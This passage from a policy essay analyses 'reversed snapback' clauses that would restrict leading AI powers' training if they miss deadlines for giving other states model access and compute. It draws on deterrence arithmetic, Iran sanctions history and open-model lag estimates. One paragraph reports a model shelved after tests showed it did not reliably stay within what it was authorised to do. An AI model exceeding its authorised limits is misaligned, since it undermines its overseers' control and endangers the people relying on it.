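Finke's test is that a condition for ending limits should reflect whether the danger has passed. A reversed snapback fails this test because it depends on a delivery date, which has nothing to do with danger. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would lift its limits only after developments such as years of proven success in making AI systems do what people intend.

One reply is that the clause is about equal treatment. The incumbents obtained their exemption by promising access, so they couldn't complain about losing it if they broke that promise. But the parties could also restore equality by freeing the claimant states, so equal treatment doesn't explain why anyone should want the limits. If safety was the reason for restricting countries with small AI industries, it was an even better reason to restrict the countries with the largest ones from the first day.

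Another reply is that the limits are a penalty, justified as reciprocity. Trade agreements work this way. Mexico's tariffs were unrelated to the safety of American lorries or the quality of the goods it taxed, and few people would call them irrational for that reason. This is a fair answer, but it changes which limits the parties should choose. A good penalty falls mainly on the party at fault, is easy to remove and is roughly proportionate to the breach. Suspending sales in the claimant states' markets comes fairly close to this standard, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be disproportionate because it would stop nearly all frontier development in a country over what might be a partial shortfall.

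The remaining reply starts from the MIRI draft's acknowledgment that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Suppose that restricting the incumbents has an expected safety benefit *B* and a downside *C*, and that making them keep their promises is worth *R*. If *B* is greater than *C*, the restrictions should apply from the start. If *B* is zero, the restrictions are purely a penalty. But if *B* is somewhat smaller than *C*, the parties could reasonably exempt the incumbents at first and restrict them after a broken promise, provided that *B* + *R* is greater than *C*.

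This answers the objection in principle by describing a case in which a limit is neither urgent nor pointless, but it is less certain that many governments would be in that case. MIRI's researchers think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, which puts *B* far above *C*. A government that sees AI mainly as a race would put *B* close to zero. The values would also change between signing and the deadline as models improved, so a limit that seemed optional in 2027 might be urgent by 2029.

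If the leading powers refuse to be restricted from the start, some supporters of strict limits might accept the clause's conditional limits as better than none. But these supporters would then gain from a missed deadline. A claimant state that mainly wanted AI to slow down could delay its own preparations or exaggerate a small shortfall to try to bring the limits into force. Independent assessors would catch some of this, though probably not all.

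The agreement could reduce the conflict by keeping two lists. The first would contain limits that the parties consider necessary for safety. These would bind everyone from the first day, and the parties could lift them only on evidence about safety. The second would contain additional limits of uncertain value, such as a temporary halt to the largest training runs, and the reversed snapback would apply only to these. Delivering the promised access would end the halt but not the safety limits. Incumbents might refuse the first list, and the clause could not replace it, because meeting an access deadline is no substitute for a judgement about danger.

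### Unsafe systems delivered on time

A deadline with a penalty could also tempt incumbents to hand over systems that aren't ready. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If OpenAI had promised that model to 60 countries by October, with a halt to the company's training as the penalty for lateness, it would have had much more reason to release the model anyway.

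The sample clause avoids the worst of this by promising a model close to the best one already on sale, so no company has to release a model it is withholding from its own customers. But if a rival's new model were more than seven index points better than anything an incumbent could offer, the incumbent would have to rush out an improved model or miss the deadline. The parties could solve this by letting the incumbent buy accounts on the rival's model for the claimant states.

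An exception for safety is hard to write. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which says that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. If the parties excused any delay until tests had shown a model to be safe, an incumbent could claim indefinitely that its testing was unfinished. With no exception, an incumbent that considered its model dangerous would have to either release it or accept a penalty.

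The 14-day pause for security incidents in the sample clause may be too short for a serious fault. A longer pause could be allowed on the condition that the company starts no larger training runs while the model is closed to everyone on safety grounds. A fault serious enough to withdraw a model worldwide is usually a good reason to wait before building a more powerful one. The condition would also discourage false claims of a fault, since a company making one would have to delay its own larger training runs. But a company might hide a real fault to avoid the halt, so inspectors would need access to its incident records.

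The parties should set deadlines with automatic penalties only for hosted access and computing time. If a company discovers a danger after delivery, it can close hosted accounts, but it can't take back model files it has handed over, and anyone who obtains those files can remove the safeguards. The penalty for late delivery, by comparison, ends within weeks of the access arriving. Any transfer of the models themselves should therefore follow a slower procedure in which a missed date has no automatic consequence.

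## Whether the threat would make delay costly enough

An incumbent that could deliver promised access on time may still prefer to wait, because waiting lengthens its lead and leaves more computing power for its own companies. *G* is its gain from waiting, *L* is its loss if the restrictions take hold, and *q* is the chance that they do. An incumbent that considers only its own gains and losses will delay whenever *G* is greater than *q* × *L*.

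The restrictions take hold only if someone finds the breach, someone triggers the clause and the incumbent obeys. So *q* is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Our ‘Snapbacks’ Became Iran’s Nuclear Blackmail* (2015) lists similar steps in its criticism of the Iranian clause, pointing to the time it takes to detect a violation, agree that it is one, raise it with Iran, restore the sanctions and enforce them.

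Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's delay is worth 12 billion dollars to an incumbent and a year under the restrictions would cost it 36 billion. The threat deters the incumbent only if *q* is greater than 12/36, or one third. If the chances of discovery, triggering and obedience are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, their product, *q*, is 0.24. The expected loss is about 8.6 billion dollars, so the incumbent delays. If the chance of obedience rises to 0.8, *q* rises to 0.384 and the expected loss to about 13.8 billion, which is more than the delay is worth.

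Better monitoring alone wouldn't have fixed the first version. Even if monitors found every breach, *q* would reach only 0.30 because the later steps would still fail so often.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of restraint between two AI powers, reaches a more hopeful result about detection. If the country that starts behind secretly advances, its rival has 12 months to catch it. Monitors would need to average only about 0.032 findings a month to make cheating unattractive, which means catching the cheat about 32 per cent of the time. But in the model a country that gets caught loses its advantage at once, whereas a restriction on a late incumbent would still have to be triggered and enforced. The model also has a second stable outcome in which both countries race ahead, so deterrence makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

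The size of *L* is uncertain too. Feaver and Lorber, a political scientist and a lawyer, argue that the effects of sanctions are hard to predict and that the targeting often goes wrong. The National Interest's *The Sanctions Myth* (2015) rejects the belief that sophisticated sanctions can solve intractable security problems. Negotiators drafting an annex in 2027 would find it similarly hard to predict how much an incumbent would lose from a halt to training in 2029.

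Even a very large loss may not change a government's mind. Drezner's *How not to sanction* compares the UN sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars with the American sanctions on Iran from 2018. Neither brought observable concessions, despite imposing crippling costs. These cases are weaker evidence about threats, because sanctions are not imposed when the threat of them works. They do suggest that once an incumbent has decided to accept the restrictions, making them harsher may achieve little.

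### Why claimant states might stay silent

The 0.6 chance of a trigger in the example may be too high, because a claimant state that gives notice to get more access could lose the access it already has. If an incumbent has opened 12,000 of 50,000 promised accounts, it could find a reason to close those accounts. It could also retaliate with tariffs or by holding up chip exports.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a claimant state values the missing access at 10 and sees a 0.5 chance that triggering the clause would bring it. The expected benefit is 5. If the state expects to lose 3 in suspended accounts and 4 through retaliation, a total of 7, it will not trigger the clause, even if the clause is legally sound and the breach is obvious. If the chance of success rises to 0.8, the expected benefit becomes 8 and the state gives notice. Claimant states are therefore more willing to trigger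 a clause that they expect incumbents to obey, so obedience affects whether the clause is used as well as whether it works.

The E3 faced this problem with Iran. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear deal has dueling sanctions 'snapbacks'*, Iran's right to resume enrichment amounted to a snapback of its own. When the E3 gave notice, Grajewski warned that Iran could respond by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or ending its cooperation with inspectors. She thought the threat to leave might be a bluff, because Iran had already severely restricted inspections. But if Iran did leave, she thought it would probably end diplomacy and increase calls for military action.

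The E3 triggered the clause partly because their power to do so was about to expire. If claimant states kept a similar power until they received the promised access, they could always put off a confrontation for another month.

Having many claimant states makes it more likely that at least one gives notice, but less so than if each state decided independently. If each of 60 states had an independent 3 per cent chance of giving notice, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one did. But a threat that frightened one state would probably frighten others, and each state would prefer that another took the risk, since a successful notice could help them all.

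Agreements between equals avoid much of this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two sides that both want to avoid the dangers of an AI race. If one side detects that the other has defected, it can immediately abandon the agreement too, and the defector no longer benefits from the other side's restraint. A claimant state with few chips can also threaten to abandon the agreement, but an incumbent may not care much if it follows through.

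### Making the threat easier to carry out

One answer is to take the decision away from the claimant states. The secretariat could count the working accounts on the due date and start the clock itself if any were missing. The chance of a trigger would then be close to 1, and *q* would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.40, which is enough to deter the incumbent even if obedience stays poor. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can strengthen its position by giving up its freedom to choose. Here, the incumbent would gain little by pressuring the claimant states, because they couldn't stop the clock.

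However, the sample clause lets a two-thirds vote postpone the limits, so the incumbent could pressure the voters instead. Governments may also refuse to accept an automatic penalty. While preparing an experiment for *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) tested different descriptions of a trade agreement on several people directly involved in American trade decisions. Those people judged automatic enforcement implausible in any foreseeable trade law.

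Another answer is a milder restriction. Claimant states might hesitate to halt all large training runs in a country over some missing accounts, but they might be willing to suspend sales of one company's services, which they could enforce at their own borders. If this cost the incumbent 18 billion dollars, half as much as before, but the chance of the restriction being triggered rose to 0.9 and the chance of it being obeyed rose to 0.95, it would just about deter the delay.

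| Invented case | Found | Triggered | Obeyed | *q* | *L* (billion dollars) | Expected loss (billion dollars) | Deters a gain of 12 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 36 | 8.6 | No |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 36 | 10.8 | No |
| Better obedience | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.384 | 36 | 13.8 | Yes |
| Automatic trigger | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 36 | 14.4 | Yes |
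| Milder restriction | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.684 | 18 | 12.3 | Barely |

The American government made a similar argument for flexibility in 2015, when a Treasury official told critics of the Iran deal that snapback "does not have to be all or nothing" and that the response to small violations could be smaller, according to The Jewish Press (2015). That was truer of American sanctions than of UN sanctions, because snapback under Resolution 2231 restores all six earlier resolutions together.

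Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, reviews cases from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and concludes that gradual escalation and weak enforcement let targets adapt instead of complying. An AI company that expected a sales ban to grow slowly could use the time to find customers elsewhere. The parties would do better to agree on a moderate restriction that takes full effect immediately than on one that starts near zero and increases every month.

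A sales ban also needs many governments to apply it. RUSI wrote of Iran that multilateral sanctions are only as strong as their weakest link, and that refusal by Russia and China would encourage others to disregard them. The Washington Institute's *Will Renewed UN Sanctions Bring Iran Back to the Table?* likewise expected little economic effect if China sidestepped the sanctions. If a few large claimant states kept buying from a late incumbent, the others would be less likely to obey the ban.

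### Ending the restrictions on delivery

Iacoviello identifies three things that make sanctions effective: the senders can bear their own costs, the target has few alternative markets or technologies, and the commitment to remove the sanctions after compliance is credible. A reversed snapback meets the third condition well, because the limits end when the access works. The incumbent knows exactly what it has to do, and no state can add demands later.

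But quick removal also reduces *L*. In the timetable for the sample clause, the incumbent delivered 58 days late and spent 21 days under the limits. If delay is worth 1 billion dollars a month and the limits cost 3 billion a month, as in the invented example, the incumbent would gain about 1.9 billion from the delay and lose about 2.1 billion if the limits took hold. With *q* at 0.384, its expected loss would be only 0.8 billion. So a clause could easily fail to deter a two-month delay even if it deters a year-long one.

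The parties could fix this by making the limits last at least as long as the access was late. Fifty-eight days of limits would cost the incumbent about 5.7 billion dollars. Its expected loss would be 2.2 billion, which is more than the gain from delay. Each extra day of delay would add a day of limits, so the incumbent would still have a reason to deliver after the limits began. Under this rule, removal of the limits would be slightly less immediate but just as predictable, and mistakes would be more expensive.

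### Why incumbents would sign

Incumbents would sign the arrangement only if they expected to gain more from the claimant states' restraint and goodwill than they would lose by keeping the promise and risking the penalty. A government that sees no threat in the claimant states' AI programmes would gain little from their restraint.

Reassurance is a more plausible motive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It describes costly signals, which convey a country's intentions or change its incentives by altering the costs it faces, and foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible. Signing a reversed snapback would be a costly signal about access. Handing over part of the computing power before the claimant countries accepted limits would be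 closer to a foreclosure guarantee, because the incumbent couldn't delay what it had already delivered.

The experiment by Hafner-Burton and her colleagues gives some idea of how officials might react. Their 95 American participants had an average of 22 years' experience in government, business or interest groups, and included former members of Congress. Each read about a trade agreement and estimated the chance that they would sign it. For some randomly chosen participants, the agreement had an independent mechanism that promptly took benefits away from violators, while for the rest it had no formal penalty. The researchers then told everyone that there was a 50 per cent chance that their own country would fail to comply, and asked them to estimate again.

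Before the warning, 64 per cent of participants put their chance of signing above 60 per cent, compared with 37 per cent afterwards. The average chance fell by about 15 percentage points. The fall was about 3 points larger when the agreement had a penalty, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants who valued future rewards more were more reluctant to sign once they doubted their country's compliance, which fits with concern about reputation or long-term retaliation.

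For a reversed snapback, this suggests that doubts about meeting the deadline could deter officials more than the penalty itself. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also report, from other work, that enforcement made people more likely to join. An incumbent might therefore accept a penalty for late access if it was confident of delivering on time, as with accounts for a model already on sale. The evidence is limited because the penalty in the experiment removed some of a trade agreement's benefits, and a halt to training could frighten officials far more.

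Incumbents would also fear being restricted wrongly. Suppose an incumbent meets all ten of its deadlines, but at each one there is a 5 per cent chance that a miscount or a dishonest complaint triggers the restrictions anyway. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful restriction is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

The cost to the incumbent depends on how quickly the assessors correct a mistake. The incumbent would face an average of half a wrongful restriction over the ten deadlines. In the invented example, the expected cost would be about 1 billion dollars if each restriction lasted three weeks, but 18 billion if each lasted a year, which is more than the gain from a year's delay. Reducing the error rate to 1 per cent would cut the chance of at least one mistake to about 10 per cent.

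Many changes that strengthen the threat also make these errors more likely or more harmful. For example, an automatic trigger prevents the claimant states from overlooking a harmless fault. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a similar tension. Deterrence requires a minimum rate of findings, participation requires that the rate not exceed a maximum, and an agreement can meet both conditions only if the minimum is below the maximum. Likewise, some reversed snapbacks would be too weak to deter delay, and others would be too dangerous to sign. If a government expects to gain a great deal from delay, there may be no workable design in between.

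A disputed trigger could also damage later agreements. After the United States tried to invoke snapback against Iran in 2020, Nephew (2020) wrote in *The Implications of an Iran Sanctions Snapback*, a commentary for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, that he expected the United States to find it difficult or impossible to negotiate such a clause again. Nobody had the authority to settle that dispute, so incumbents would have good reason to insist on an arbiter before they signed.

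The threat could cost AI companies money even if nobody used it. Shearman & Sterling's *Iran Sanctions* (2015) warned businesses that the snapback provisions created a real risk for foreign investors in Iran. Investors in an AI company might similarly demand higher returns if its government's failure to open some accounts could stop the company's next training run. The company would bear this cost from the day its government signed, so it would lobby for a narrow clause or none at all.

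Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains why a lasting penalty can delay an agreement. He divides international cooperation into two phases, bargaining over which deal to adopt and then preventing cheating on it. He agrees with earlier theorists that the second phase is easier when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. But in the first phase, governments that expect to live with a deal for a long time have more reason to hold out for better terms.

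A reversed snapback would produce both effects. The longer it bound the incumbents, the more they would care about every number in the annex. The claimant states would have similar reasons to hold out over the quality of the access. But delay would hurt the incumbents less, because they could keep training larger models during the talks. A short first agreement, with a few deadlines and a moderate penalty, might therefore be easier to conclude than a permanent one.

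### Why they would stay

A right to withdraw limits *L*. If leaving the agreement would cost an incumbent 10 billion dollars in lost markets and goodwill, it would leave rather than face restrictions costing 36 billion. The clause could therefore cost it at most 10 billion, which is less than the 12 billion it gains from a year's delay. The threat would fail even if it were certain that the missed deadline would be discovered, the clause triggered and the restrictions obeyed.

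The sample clause is meant to prevent this by keeping a departing incumbent bound for every access date already set. This legally preserves *L*, but it may lower *q*, because a government that has decided to leave is less likely to obey. Opinio Juris' *Those “Snap-Back” Sanctions in the Iran Deal Have a Pretty Big Loophole* (2015) argued that a future American president could leave the Iran deal without violating international law or the US Constitution, because the deal wasn't binding, and the next president did leave. A binding treaty would make leaving harder to justify, but not physically difficult.

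Leaving the agreement could also hurt the incumbent less over time. An incumbent that expects to be far ahead in five years can't credibly promise today that it will still want the agreement then. The claimant states could partly protect themselves by spreading the incumbent's benefits over the life of the deal. For example, they might open their markets or public contracts to its AI companies one year at a time, and renew only after each delivery. The incumbent would then always have something to lose by leaving.

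### Open models and the value of late access

Claimant states wouldn't depend entirely on the incumbents' promises, because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

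If an incumbent promised one particular model and delivered it four months late, the claimant states could probably download a model about as good by then, so the late delivery would be worth little more than none. Under the longest postponement in the sample clause, limits would begin 111 days after the missed date, when the four months were nearly over.

The lag varies around the four-month average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because people who run private tests sometimes use outside hosting services that degrade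 open models' performance.

A lag of several months may not matter much for everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that earned the American company Anthropic its revenue. A ministry needing help with software could use one of these while it waited. A bank defending itself against the newest cyberattacks would have more reason to want the frontier model.

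The sample clause requires only a model within seven index points of the best one on sale. Open models are about eight points behind on average, so an incumbent could meet the deadline with a model barely better than a free one. This is another reason to instead promise claimant states whatever the incumbent sells to its own business customers.

When outside suppliers offer a similar model, an incumbent gains less by withholding its own, so *G* falls. Claimant states have less to fear from losing their accounts, so they are more likely to trigger the clause, and a ban on the incumbent's services harms them less. But they would have less reason to accept limits on their own AI development in return for access to the incumbent's model.

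Computing power is harder to replace than a model. A state can download a model for free, but it needs chips to run it for millions of people, and those chips are scarce. An incumbent's hold over claimant states would therefore come increasingly from computing time, so the parties should probably attach the heavier penalty to the promise of computing time.

Some of the outside supply also comes from companies the agreement would cover. GLM and Kimi are made by the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, and China would be one of the incumbents. If China missed a deadline, halting its companies' training would also stop the next generation of the free models that claimant states had come to rely on. Those states might then hesitate to trigger the clause against China, even if they were ready to use it against the United States.
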